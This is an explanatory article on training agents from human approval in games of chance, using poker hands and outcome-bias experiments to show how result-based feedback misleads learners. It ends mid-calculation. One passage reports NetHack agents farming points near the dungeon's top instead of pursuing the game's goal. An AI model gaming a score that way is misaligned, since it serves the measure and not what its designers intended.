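# Learning from human feedback in games where a worse action can pay more than the best one

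## Training an agent by approval when the game is partly luck

In interactive reinforcement learning, a person, called the trainer, watches a computer program act and signals approval or disapproval. The program adjusts its behaviour to earn more approval. The method depends on the trainer's judgement, and games of chance make judging hard because a poor move sometimes wins and a good one sometimes loses. This can happen within a single hand of Texas hold'em, a popular form of poker.

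The program is playing against one opponent. Before the deal, both players put in a forced bet, the larger of which is called the big blind. Each then receives two private cards, and the program gets a nine and an eight. In each round of betting, a player who faces a bet may fold (give up the hand and everything already staked), call (match the bet) or raise (increase it). If one player folds, the other takes the pot and neither shows any cards. Neither folds in this hand, so the dealer turns up three shared cards, which both players may use, and they bet again. The dealer then turns up a fourth shared card, and a third round of betting begins. The shared cards are now a king, a six, a five and a two, all of different suits. The pot holds 1,000 chips, and the opponent, who has a king among his private cards, bets his last 1,000.

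The program has no pair and can win only if the last shared card is a seven, which would complete a run from five to nine. The deck holds four sevens. The program calls anyway, and the card is a seven. The opponent has no chips left to bet, so both players turn over their private cards, and the best five-card hand made from a player's two private cards and the five shared ones wins. The program collects 3,000 chips. The trainer must now rate the call by pressing one of two buttons, marked "good" and "bad".

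The right button is "bad". Suppose the program has good reason to think that this opponent bets his last chips only with a pair of kings or something stronger. Then it wins if a seven comes, which happens about 9% of the time, and loses otherwise. A win brings in 2,000 chips (the 1,000 in the pot and the opponent's 1,000) and a loss costs 1,000, so the call pays on average

$$0.09 \times 2000 - 0.91 \times 1000 = -730 \text{ chips.}$$

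The program is an *agent*, and folding, calling and raising are its *actions*. The *realised reward* is what an action paid on one occasion, luck included. For the call, it was a gain of 2,000 chips, counting from the moment of decision. The *expected value* is the average the action would pay over all possible chance outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For the call, it was a loss of 730 chips. The *optimal action* is the one with the highest expected value given what the agent could know when it chose. Folding has an expected value of zero, since the chips already in the pot are gone either way, so folding was optimal whatever card came next. The seven was already lying in the deck when the program called, and anyone able to see it would have called too, but the definition leaves that knowledge out because the program did not have it.

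The calculation is harder earlier in a hand, because the value of a call depends on bets still to come. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, uses the standard notation $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ for the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and then following policy $\pi$, a rule for choosing actions. In poker the agent sees only part of $s$, so it has to average over the cards the opponent might hold as well as the cards still to come. Both averages depend on how the opponent plays. A trainer at the table sees only one card dealt and the result of one pot, not these quantities.

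Poker players use the word "resulting" for judging a decision by its result. Annie Duke, a professional player who had studied psychology at graduate school, contrasted poker with chess in *The Resulting Fallacy Is Ruining Your Decisions* (Nautilus, 2017). A chess player who loses can be fairly sure of having made a bad move somewhere and can look for it, but a poker player may have played the hand perfectly and still lost. Duke still counted results as evidence. We can learn a lot about a driver from fifteen car accidents in a year but very little from one, and a single poker hand is like the one accident.

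The statistician Mark Otto's *Winning Isn't the Only Thing* (Amstat News, 2026) names the four combinations of good or bad decisions with good or bad outcomes. In the hand above, the opponent's sound bet lost, which Otto calls a "bad beat", and the program's unsound call won, which he calls "dumb luck". He describes dumb luck as "dangerous because it teaches repetition of bad decisions". Otto had people in mind, but the warning fits a machine that learns from approval even better, since its learning rule is designed to make approved actions more frequent. Otto also notes that television viewers who can see every player's private cards feel sure that they would have played the hand better. A trainer who sees all the cards has the same unfair advantage over the agent, even before the last card is dealt.

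### The forms feedback takes

The two buttons are the simplest kind of *evaluative feedback*, a signal of approval or disapproval of something the agent did. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, built an early system of this kind, called TAMER, that could use any signal a computer could turn into a number, such as a button press or a spoken "yes" or "no". One of their agents played Tetris. In their instructions, Knox and Stone asked its trainers to teach it "through positive and negative reinforcement", with about ten minutes of practice before a session of about fifteen minutes.

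A trainer can also stay silent, and designers disagree about what silence means. TAMER learns nothing from it, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention or may have left, satisfied with the result. Other systems that Zhang and colleagues describe count silence as a neutral zero, and in one experiment, changing the trainers' instructions changed what their silence meant. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) note in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that silence can amount to tacit agreement, and that people who choose when to respond tend to do so when they feel strongly. In poker, big pots probably provoke the strongest feelings, so a trainer who responds only occasionally may well do so when luck has moved the most chips.

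A trainer can also compare stretches of play instead of judging one action at a time. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a person watches two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls them equal or declines to compare them. Such a choice is called a *preference*. A hold'em trainer might compare a stretch in which the agent folds its nine and eight with another in which it calls and hits the seven. The problem of luck remains, because the trainer sees how both stretches ended.

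Finally, the trainer can correct the agent. The most complete correction names the action the agent should have taken, such as "fold", but this requires the trainer to know that action. *CueLearner* (2025) describes relative feedback, in which the trainer picks from a few simple options to indicate how the action should change, without having to supply the best one. In hold'em, for example, the trainer might say "bet less". This gives the agent more information than "bad", but a trainer who has just watched a large bet lose may say it even if the bet was the right size.

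### Why ask a person when the game keeps score

Hold'em already has a score, in chips, and an agent can learn from it without a human trainer. A human trainer is easy to justify in some other games, because the score is a poor measure of what the designers want. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) gives the example of NetHack, a dungeon game that awards points for killing monsters, collecting gold and descending through the levels. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed near the top of the dungeon and killed monsters repeatedly instead of making progress towards the actual goal of the game. *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn* (2026) reports experiments in the strategy game Freeciv in which the current score frequently did not match how the game eventually turned out. Off-the-shelf language models also had difficulty recognising these "scoreboard traps", so an outside judge won't necessarily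 do better than the score.

Poker does not have this defect, because players are after chips and the better player ends up with them in the long run. But Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, a test of poker-playing programs, observe that a winning player could lose over a fairly large sample of hands. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, announced a hold'em tournament for current language models at Google DeepMind and described the challenge as one of "quantifying uncertainty". For an agent that has to learn something from each hand, the chip count is accurate on average but very noisy.

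A person could, in principle, give better feedback than the chip count. Knox and Stone built TAMER on the idea that an attentive trainer can consider an action's long-term effects and judge it within moments of seeing it. An ordinary reinforcement learner has to wait for the reward and then work out which of its many earlier actions led to it. In the hand above, a trainer who knows the odds can press "bad" before the last card appears, giving the agent information about expected value that the 3,000 chips do not. A trainer who waits for the seven and presses "good" spends time passing on only the chip count. The argument for human feedback in a game of chance therefore holds only to the extent that trainers judge the decision rather than the result.

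Human feedback has other advantages. Christiano and colleagues used about an hour of human comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a goal that is unclear how to express as a hand-written reward. On some tasks that did have a reward, their agents learned better from people than from the reward, possibly because people gave credit for progress along the way. Knox and Stone add that trainers need no programming skill, can reduce the number of trials an agent needs, and can train whatever behaviour they prefer. For example, someone might want a practice opponent that bluffs far too often, which rewarding the agent for chips won would not produce.

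A strong poker program can be built without human approval. GTO Wizard AI, the superhuman agent in Provost and colleagues' benchmark, learned by playing hundreds of millions of hands against itself, enough for good and bad luck to largely cancel out. No human trainer could give feedback that many times. The contractors who gave feedback for Christiano and colleagues compared between several hundred and several thousand pairs of clips per task, and with so few judgements, a handful of lucky pots can strongly affect what an agent learns.

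### The problem as He, Chen and An stated it

He, Chen and An (2020), in *Learning Behaviors with Uncertain Human Feedback*, brought the difficulty into the study of feedback models, and Texas hold'em was their illustration. The reward of a worse action varies by chance, they observe, and sometimes exceeds the reward of the best one. In symbols, let $a^*$ be the optimal action, $a$ a worse one, and $R$ the realised reward. Then

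$$\mathbb{E}[R(a)] < \mathbb{E}[R(a^*)] \quad \text{and yet} \quad P\big(R(a) > R(a^*)\big) > 0.$$

They conclude from this that trainers are likely to approve of worse actions, disapprove of optimal ones, and give no feedback in confusing situations. In their account, a trainer who gives no feedback may be confused or may consider the action "not bad, but not good either".

The closest earlier algorithms modelled the trainer's habits, including staying silent, but He and colleagues objected to their assumption that approval is meant only for the optimal action and that all other actions are equally wrong. Those algorithms would treat a hold'em player who bets slightly too much the same as one who folds a pair of aces. He and colleagues replaced this assumption with a model in which approval becomes gradually less likely the further an action is from the one the trainer favours.

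A worse action can certainly pay more than the best one, as happens with the nine and eight about one time in eleven. How trainers respond to this is a claim about human behaviour, and it combines two problems that can occur separately. A trainer may not know which action is best, which would spoil the feedback even if the trainer never saw how the hand ended. Or a trainer may know that the call was bad and still view it more favourably when it wins, a tendency that psychologists call outcome bias. Teaching the trainer the odds would help with the first problem but might do nothing for the second.

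He and colleagues used poker as a motivating example but ran no poker experiment. Their human participants trained a virtual dog to catch rats and taught a lamp their preferred brightness. The remaining tests used simulated trainers in the same two settings. The dog task involves luck because the rat's location is random, so the dog can miss it even from the best position. In the lamp task, the uncertainty comes from people's own sense of what is comfortable.

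## How often the worse action pays more, and what that teaches the agent

The argument of He and colleagues requires only some chance that a worse action will pay more than the best one. In hold'em that chance can be well over half. The call with the nine and eight was a bad action that occasionally wins, but a good action that usually loses causes more trouble for an agent that learns from approval. A single hypothetical bet, with figures from simple arithmetic, shows why.

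### A good call that usually loses

Players call the fifth shared card the river. The river is out, the pot holds 100 chips, and the opponent bets 50. The agent's hand beats 30% of the hands with which this opponent would make this bet. A winning call brings in 150 chips (the pot and the bet) and a losing one costs 50, so the call pays on average

$$0.3 \times 150 - 0.7 \times 50 = +10 \text{ chips.}$$

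Calling is the optimal action because it pays more on average than folding, which pays 0. But the call loses 70% of the time, and in those cases folding would have paid more.

A trainer who kept an honest count of chips would eventually discover that calling is right. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the results scatter around their average, is

$$\sqrt{0.3 \times (150-10)^2 + 0.7 \times (-50-10)^2} = \sqrt{8400} \approx 92 \text{ chips,}$$

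or nine times the average gain. After ten calls, the agent is behind 38% of the time, and after a hundred, about 11% of the time. The average of $n$ calls has a standard error of $92/\sqrt{n}$, and a common rule of thumb asks for an average at least two standard errors from zero before ruling out luck. That takes about 336 calls. Hold'em rarely repeats a situation exactly, so no trainer will sit through 336 copies of this one.

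Now suppose that the trainer presses "good" when a call wins, presses "bad" when it loses, and stays silent after a fold. The program scores these responses as 1, −1 and 0, the coding that He and colleagues used for one of the standard algorithms in their comparison. The average approval for calling is

$$0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times (-1) = -0.4.$$

Folding averages 0, so the agent learns to fold and gives up an average of 10 chips each time. More feedback makes this mistake more likely. "Bad" outnumbers "good" about 85% of the time after ten calls, and more than 99.99% of the time after a hundred. The average approval for calling is two standard errors below zero after 21 calls, so the agent reaches the wrong conclusion 16 times faster than an agent that counts chips reaches the right one.

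The trainer might instead treat every fold as a lost hand and press "bad". Folding would then average −1, and any call with some chance of winning would look better. The agent would correctly call here, but it would also call with the nine and eight, because that call averages −0.82 even though it loses 730 chips on average.

### Noise, bias and missing information

Feedback on the river call can go wrong in three ways, each with its own remedy. One is *noise*, the scatter of results around their average. Noise is the chip counter's only problem, and more calls reduce it.

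*Bias* is the error that remains however many calls the agent makes. Over many calls, average win-or-lose approval comes to reflect how often an action wins, but the agent needs to learn how much the action earns on average. A player who calls a bet of $b$ into a pot of $P$ breaks even by winning a fraction $b/(P+2b)$ of the time. This fraction is 25% in the example, a third for a bet the size of the pot, and always less than half. Because win-or-lose approval turns positive only at 50%, a trainer who judges river calls by their results will discourage every profitable call that wins less than half the time.

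Large bluffs can produce the opposite error. *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (2015) describes a hand in which the computer player bet around 19,000 chips into a pot of around 1,700. A pure bluff of that size, which loses whenever the opponent calls, has to succeed 92% of the time to break even. If it succeeded 80% of the time, it would receive an average approval of +0.6 but lose an average of 2,440 chips per attempt. An agent that learned from such approval would fold too many decent hands and risk far too much on bluffs. Training an agent to imitate winning runs can cause the same error.

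*Missing information* arises because nobody shows their cards after a fold, so the agent finds out what a call would have paid only by calling. An agent that loses its first few calls will call less, so it has fewer chances to find out that it was unlucky. Researchers call this the hot stove effect. *Adaptation as information restriction* traces it to the tendency to repeat whatever has succeeded, and concludes that learning is biased against risky and unfamiliar options.

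A learner can come to underestimate an option without giving up on it completely. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2024) considers a learner who tries an option twice, then tries it ten more times if the average so far is positive but only once more if it is negative. The option's payoffs follow a normal distribution with a true average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. If each learner estimates the payoff by averaging everything observed, the mean estimate across many learners is −0.141, and 58.7% of the estimates are below zero. This happens because the first two results make up two thirds of the final average after a bad start, but only one sixth after a good one. With a standard deviation of 5, the bias is five times as large.

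The river call can go through the same procedure. Both of the first two calls lose 49% of the time, and those learners make just one more. The others make ten more. Averaged over all learners, the estimated value of calling is

$$0.49 \times \frac{-100+10}{3} + 0.42 \times \frac{100+100}{12} + 0.09 \times \frac{300+100}{12} = -4.7 \text{ chips,}$$

although the true value is +10. Every learner here counts chips honestly, and the only thing wrong is the choice of when to stop looking. The bias fades if the learner keeps sampling. Denrell also examines learners who update their beliefs by the rules of probability and so allow for the size of the sample. They show no bias on average, but in the normally distributed case most of them still end up with an estimate that is too low.

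An agent can guard against this by occasionally calling to gain information, at some cost in chips. A trainer who can see the opponent's cards could also tell the agent what its folded hands would have paid, but those results would be as noisy as any others.

### Feedback in proportion to the payoff

The obvious way to remove the bias is to scale approval to the number of chips won or lost, so that the praise for winning 150 is three times as strong as the blame for losing 50. The average approval is then proportional to the average payoff of +10. Economists who study simple learning rules have found that few alternatives would work.

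In *Why Imitate, and if so, How?*, Schlag (1996) imagines a population in which each member picks an action, sees what one other member did and earned, and decides whether to copy it. Nobody remembers earlier rounds. Schlag shows that a rule of copying anyone who did better "can not distinguish between lucky payoffs and certain payoffs". His counterexample has one action with a certain payoff and another that pays either a low or a high amount. The river call has the same structure, with a certain 0 for folding and either −50 or 150 for calling. With these payoffs, the rule fails whenever the low payoff has a probability between 50% and 75%, and here it is 70%. When a caller and a folder compare results, the folder has usually done better, so in a very large population that mixes at random, everyone ends up folding.

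The rule that works is to copy a better result with a probability proportional to how much better it was. Payoffs in the example span 200 chips, so a folder who sees a caller win 150 switches with probability 150/200 = 0.75, and a caller who has just lost 50 switches to folding with probability 50/200 = 0.25. These cases arise with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, so the rate of switching is 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.225 towards calling and 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.175 towards folding. The population therefore drifts towards calling, the better action. Schlag proves that a rule of this kind improves expected payoffs in every environment only if net switching is proportional to the difference in payoffs.

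A similar result holds for an individual who learns from experience alone, which is closer to the position of an agent with a trainer. Börgers, Morales and Sarin (2004), in *Expedient and Monotone Learning Rules*, asked which rules improve performance when the learner starts with very little knowledge. Oyarzun and Sarin (2011), in *Learning and Risk Aversion*, restate their finding that a rule must respond linearly to payoffs if it is to favour the action with the highest expected payoff in every environment. Oyarzun and Sarin also found that if the response flattens as payoffs grow, the learner drifts towards safer actions, as though it disliked risk.

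Human approval probably levels off as winnings grow, since a trainer can only be so enthusiastic. Suppose the trainer's praise matches the chips won or lost but stops growing at 100. The average feedback for calling then falls from +10 to 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 50 = −5, so the agent folds.

Finer ratings can help. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (Elahi, Oguchienti et al., 2025) replaces the two buttons with a score on several levels, given at the end of each episode. It proves that its algorithm's regret, the total expected score lost by not acting optimally, grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. But an agent that maximises its expected score also maximises its expected chips only if the scores rise in even steps with the chips. The table applies several ways of scoring to the river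 call.

| How the trainer scores | Call wins 150 | Call loses 50 | Fold | Average for calling | Agent learns to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win or lose, silent after a fold | 1 | −1 | 0 | −0.4 | fold |
| Win or lose, fold treated as a loss | 1 | −1 | −1 | −0.4 | call |
| Chips | 150 | −50 | 0 | +10 | call |
| Chips, with praise capped at 100 | 100 | −50 | 0 | −5 | fold |
| Three levels (bad, neutral, good) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | fold |
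| Five levels, one for every 50 chips | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1.2 | call |

Scaling removes the bias but doesn't reduce the noise, and it can make learning very slow. Schlag's rule works only if payoffs have known limits, and the response to any one result must be small enough that the response to the most extreme result can be proportionally larger. If a hand could win or lose 20,000 chips, an agent following the rule would switch after a 150-chip difference less than half a percent of the time.

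### What win-or-lose labels leave out

No learning algorithm can recover the value of the call from the labels alone. If the pot in the example instead holds 20 chips before the opponent bets his 50, a winning call brings in 70, the average is 0.3 × 70 − 0.7 × 50 = −14, and folding is right. The trainer's labels are the same in both games, with 30% of calls marked "good" and 70% "bad", so an agent that sees only the labels has to do the same thing in both and will be wrong in one of them. An agent that also knows the stakes can treat the labels purely as a record of how often the call wins and work out the value itself.

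Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove a general version for feedback that takes the form of comparisons. They study what they call hidden context, meaning anything that affects a person's judgement but that the learner does not receive as input. The opponent's cards fit the definition when a trainer judges after seeing them and the agent learns only from the situation at the moment of decision. The standard method gives each option a score $u$ and assumes that people prefer $a$ to $b$ with probability

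$$\frac{e^{u(a)}}{e^{u(a)}+e^{u(b)}}.$$

If the trainer prefers whichever action would have paid more, folding wins 70% of its comparisons with calling. Folding's score ends up higher than calling's by $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$, however many comparisons the trainer makes. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that with more than two options, the method ranks them by *Borda count*, the average share of comparisons that each option wins against the others. They also prove that no deterministic method can always recover the order of expected values from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

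A simulation by Siththaranjan and colleagues shows how large the error can be. The options are the numbers from 0 to 1. Each option below 0.8 is worth exactly its own number, and each option from 0.8 up is worth either double its number or nothing, with equal chances. Every option's expected value is therefore its own number, so the best option is 1. The learned scores followed the Borda count rather than expected value. The Borda count ranks option 1 level with option 0.45 and puts the safe option just below 0.8 first.

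There is also a favourable case. If luck affects every option independently and in the same way, under mild conditions on its distribution, the method puts the options in the right order. Suppose that the payoffs of the best action and a worse one are independent and follow normal distributions, with averages $\mu^*$ and $\mu$ and standard deviations $\sigma^*$ and $\sigma$. The chance that the worse action pays more is

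$$P\big(R(a) > R(a^*)\big) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\mu^*-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^{*2}+\sigma^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a normal variable with average 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below $x$. The chance approaches one half as the scatter grows, but it never exceeds it, so the better action wins most of the comparisons. For an average advantage of 10 chips and a standard deviation of 92 on one side only, the formula gives 46%. The true figure for the river call is 70%, because its payoffs are lopsided, with frequent small losses and occasional large wins.

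Judging each action separately by whether it won can favor the worse action, even when payoffs are normally distributed. An action that averages 10 chips with a standard deviation of 100 makes a profit 54% of the time. One that averages 5 chips with a standard deviation of 10 makes a profit 69% of the time, so it would get more approval despite averaging half as much.

Trainers might do better by ranking actions on their record so far. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning and Equilibrium Computation with Ranking Feedback*, compare this with ranking on the current round alone. In their setting, payoffs may change arbitrarily from round to round, which is harsher than a shuffled deck. They prove that when fairly reliable rankings reflect only the current round, every algorithm can face a sequence of payoffs on which its regret keeps growing in proportion to the number of rounds,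 even with just two actions. Like the example of the two pots above, their proof uses two sequences that produce the same rankings on average but require different behaviour. Low regret is possible if payoffs change slowly, or if the trainer ranks all the actions by their average payoff to date.

Both of these positive results require trainers who make some mistakes. In the model that Liu and colleagues use, people confuse two actions more often when their payoffs are close, so the agent can infer the size of the gap from how often they do so. From a trainer who never makes mistakes, the agent can learn only which action is better, not by how much. A hold'em trainer who ranked actions by their average payoffs would also have to know what the folded hands would have paid, so the problem of missing information would return.

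### When no single action is best

In the river call, one action was better than the other. Against a strong opponent, the two are often worth exactly the same. Suppose that the pot holds 100 chips, the opponent bets 100, and the agent has a medium hand that beats all of the opponent's bluffs and none of his good hands. If a third of his bets are bluffs, calling pays

$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times 200 - \tfrac{2}{3} \times 100 = 0,$$

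the same as folding. The opponent has a reason to bluff exactly this often. If he bluffed more, the agent could profit by always calling, and if he bluffed less, by always folding. When neither player can gain by changing strategy, the two are at *equilibrium*.

*Observable Perfect Equilibrium* (2022) analyses a small game of this kind, in which the bettor knows whether his hand will win and the caller does not. Winning and losing hands are equally likely. At equilibrium, with a bet of $n$ times the pot, the bettor bets all his winning hands and a fraction $n/(1+n)$ of his losing ones. The caller can respond by calling with probability $1/(1+n)$. If the bet equals the pot, the bettor bets half his losing hands and the caller calls half the time.

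Calling and folding have equal value against the bettor's equilibrium strategy, but the bettor can exploit a caller who always does one or the other. With a pot of 100 and a bet of 100, the bettor averages 75 chips per deal at equilibrium. He can increase that to 100 by betting every hand if the caller always folds, or by betting only his winning hands if the caller always calls. Either way, the caller loses an extra 25 chips per deal once the bettor adapts, even though no single call or fold was a mistake against the bettor's original strategy.

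Win-or-lose approval would average −1/3 for these calls and push the agent to always fold. Perfect feedback would not solve the problem either, because a trainer who knew the exact expected values would give calling and folding the same score every time, and the agent would learn nothing about how often to do each. He et al. list a unique optimal action in each situation among the properties of a good feedback model, which suits their dog-training task but not hold'em.

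Two experts could also contradict each other without either being wrong. *Limit Continuous Poker* (Spears, 2026) discusses a simplified game devised by the mathematician John von Neumann, in which each player receives a number between 0 and 1 instead of cards. A caller with a middling number wins only if the bettor is bluffing, so the exact number makes no difference. Equilibrium play only requires calling with the right proportion of such hands. One trainer could teach calling with 0.5 and folding 0.4, another could teach the reverse, and both could be teaching equilibrium play. Calling with the stronger hands is still preferable, according to Spears, because it does at least as well against every opponent and better against some who make mistakes.

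The right calling rate is hard to get from a rule of thumb. *Most Important Fundamental Rule of Poker Strategy* (2019) examines one such rule, the "minimum defense frequency", $P/(b+P)$, where $P$ is the pot and $b$ is the bet. At this calling rate, a bluff with a worthless hand just breaks even. The rate is one half for a pot-sized bet, but across 100,000 randomly generated games with pot-sized bets, the best calling rate could be far from one half, and it fell as the bettor's possible hands became stronger relative to the caller's.

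Teaching an agent to mix its actions therefore requires feedback on how often to take each one. Wang, Beardsell and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* that human play is a poor source because it leans heavily towards choosing one action every time, and poker forums mostly explain memorable hands or ways to exploit weak players. They instead used more than 250 million decisions from a solver, a program that computes near-equilibrium strategies. They condensed the solver's action frequencies into short written rules and gave these to language models in eight configurations. The average distance between the models' frequencies and the solver's fell from 0.211 to 0.100, and the models' most frequent action matched the solver's 76.1% of the time, up from 57.2%.

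Repeated play can also teach the agent how often to take each action, because an opponent who adapts can exploit the wrong frequencies. Liu and colleagues prove that if all players in a simple one-move game use the paper's algorithms, the overall pattern of play approaches a weak form of equilibrium, in which no player would gain by switching to one fixed action throughout. The players receive only rankings, which are based on each action's expected payoff against the other players' current mixed strategies, or on its average over time, rather than on the result of a single deal.

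## Experiments and field data on people who judge decisions by results

Unlike the trainer in the river example, real trainers probably judge the decision as well as its result, and what an agent learns depends on how much weight they give to each. Psychologists measure the influence of the result by asking people to rate the same decision, changing only how it turned out, and comparing the ratings. If the raters know everything relevant that the decision-maker knew, any difference between the ratings is outcome bias.

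### Surgery and gambles

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, ran five experiments on whether students judge decisions by their results. In one of the stories they used, a 55-year-old man has a heart condition that causes chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeds, and in another the man dies. The students rated the quality of the thinking behind the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct).

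In the first experiment, 20 undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions. Most stories appeared twice, at separate points in the list, once with a good result and once with a bad one. Students gave the physician's decision an average rating of 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the stories, a good result raised the rating by an average of 0.70 points. Students rated the successful version higher in 44% of pairs, rated the unsuccessful version higher in 9%, and gave both the same rating in the rest. Many said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, so the design probably understated the effect.

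Baron and Hershey also tried gambles, which are closer to poker. Forty students judged people who had chosen between a riskier and a safer option, such as an 80% chance of $300 or a certain $200. Baron and Hershey told the students that a fair roulette wheel settled every gamble and that the person choosing knew no more than they did. When the person chose the safer option, the students also learned what the riskier one would have paid. The table gives the students' average ratings, on a scale from −30 to 30.

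| Riskier option | Safer option | Took the risk and won | Took the risk and lost | Played safe, risk would have lost | Played safe, risk would have won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of $300 | $200 for certain | 7.5 | −6.5 | 15.1 | 9.3 |
| 20% chance of $300 | 25% chance of $200 (won) | 12.6 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 4.5 |
| 50% chance of $200 | $100 for certain | 3.0 | −8.9 | 18.1 | 12.4 |
| 10% chance of $200 | $20 for certain | 2.1 | −4.2 | 14.6 | 8.7 |

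People who took the risk were rated 9.9 points higher on average if they won, and people who played safe were rated 5.0 points higher if the risk would have lost. A hold'em trainer who sees the next card after a fold also has information about how the risk would have turned out, and that card may affect how strongly the trainer approves of the fold.

In the first row, the gamble wins 80% of the time, so taking it gets an average rating of 0.8 × 7.5 − 0.2 × 6.5 = 4.7, while taking the certain $200 gets 0.8 × 9.3 + 0.2 × 15.1 = 10.5. An agent that learned from such ratings to maximise its average rating would take the $200, although the gamble is worth $240 on average. Outcome bias only partly explains this, because the students rated the certain $200 above the gamble even when the gamble won. A person who gets this choice once may sensibly prefer certainty, but an agent that has to win chips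 over thousands of hands should not learn that preference.

### How strongly the result pulls

Twenty students are too few to measure an effect precisely. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart story with 692 people recruited online. They preregistered the study, putting their hypotheses and planned analyses on record before collecting data. Each person read only one version, so nobody could repeat an earlier answer. Before rating the decision, participants had to answer four questions about the story correctly, including whether the operation had succeeded.

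Ratings of the physician's decision averaged 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. When the patient made the choice, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90. Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the ratings, was 1.10 for the physician and 0.77 for the patient, both large by the usual standards of psychology. The comprehension questions may have contributed to these gaps by drawing attention to the result just before people gave their ratings.

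Even after a failure, the average rating stayed on the "correct" side of zero. A bias of this size may therefore weaken approval of a good action without turning it into disapproval. Suppose that a trainer's rating is $q+b$ after a win and $q-b$ after a loss, where $q$ is the trainer's opinion of the decision and $b$ is the pull of the result. For an action that wins with probability $p$, the average rating is

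$$p(q+b) + (1-p)(q-b) = q + b(2p-1).$$

The river call wins 30% of the time, so its average rating is $q - 0.4b$. If the trainer stays silent after folds and the program scores silence as zero, the agent learns to fold when $b$ is more than 2.5 times $q$. If $q$ is the midpoint between the two ratings and $b$ is half the gap between them, the patient's decision in the 2023 study has $q = 1.33$ and $b = 0.43$. A river call with those values would average about 1.16, so the agent would still call. The gamble on $300 has $q = 0.5$ and $b = 7$, which would lower the call's average to −2.3 and lead the agent to fold.

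By this calculation, outcome bias does the most damage when the trainer thinks the decision is close, and many poker decisions are close. But the midpoint is a guess because, as Aiyer and colleagues point out, neither study had a group that rated the decision without learning the result. Success may have raised the ratings, failure may have lowered them, or both may have happened.

Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students in their first experiment whether results should count when judging a decision. Seven said no and one was unsure. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the results, but all four had rated successful decisions higher, by between 0.29 and 1.43 points.

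The online participants, by contrast, mostly thought they should take the result into account. Asked about this after giving their ratings, they averaged between 4.1 and 4.5 on a scale where 5 meant "definitely yes". Only 44 people answered on the "no" side, and they still rated the decision at 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a failure. That is a $d$ of 0.64, but with so few people the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.21 to 1.08. (The paper's discussion section describes these 44 as the people who thought results important, but the analysis selected people who answered "no".) Some participants may have been defending the ratings they had just given, but a designer who tells trainers to ignore luck still can't assume that they will agree.

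### When a result is fair evidence

Judging a decision by its result is sometimes reasonable. Baron and Hershey give the example of a space shuttle accident. An outsider who knows nothing about how engineers and managers made their decisions has good reason to suspect a bad one, because the accident is evidence that they may have known of a danger the outsider did not. Results can also reveal unknown odds. Someone who draws several red cards from a deck of unknown composition should conclude that it probably contains many red cards, whereas draws from an ordinary, reshuffled deck give no new information about its composition.

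Some participants in the surgery studies may have reasoned this way. A physician examines the patient and might notice something that the 8% figure leaves out, so a death could suggest carelessness. In both studies the bias was larger when participants judged physicians than when they judged patients who decided for themselves, which fits this explanation. But some online participants objected to a physician choosing for the patient, which complicates the comparison. Of the 48 people who gave ethical reasons for their rating, 45 had read about a physician.

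In their fourth experiment, Baron and Hershey tried to stop people from using the result to infer what the physician knew or how well the operation was done. They told 29 students that the physician had no further relevant information and did not carry out the operation. They also left out the ratings of anyone who thought that results should count. A bias of 2.9 points on the 60-point scale remained, compared with 3.5 to 5.0 points for the groups of medical stories in an earlier experiment. With a fair roulette wheel, where people can infer even less from the result, the bias was 9.9 points.

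In the fifth experiment, good results were a sign of a worse decision. Each of 111 students, all from a class on thinking and decision-making that Baron taught, imagined another student choosing a deck of cards for both of them. A red card would win them $20 each. One deck was ordinary and the other had an unknown mix of colours. In one condition, the other student drew first from the unknown deck and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching makes more sense after a black card, which suggests that the unknown deck has few red cards, than after a red one, so a chooser who lost the first draw decided better than one who won it. Yet after two wins, 13 students became more willing to let the other student choose again and one became less willing. After two losses, three became more willing and 12 less.

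Poker has both known and unknown odds. The call with the nine and eight needed one of the four sevens in a standard deck, so seeing a seven arrive doesn't help the trainer judge whether the call was wise. But when players show their cards at the end of a hand, the trainer learns something about how this opponent bets, which may be useful.

The river call gives an idea of how much. Suppose that the trainer is unsure about the opponent and considers two possibilities equally likely. Against a cautious opponent the call would win 20% of the time, and against one who bluffs often it would win 40%. The average is the familiar 30%, and the call is worth 10 chips. If the call loses, Bayes' rule lowers the probability of the frequent bluffer from one half to

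$$\frac{0.6}{0.6+0.8} \approx 0.43.$$

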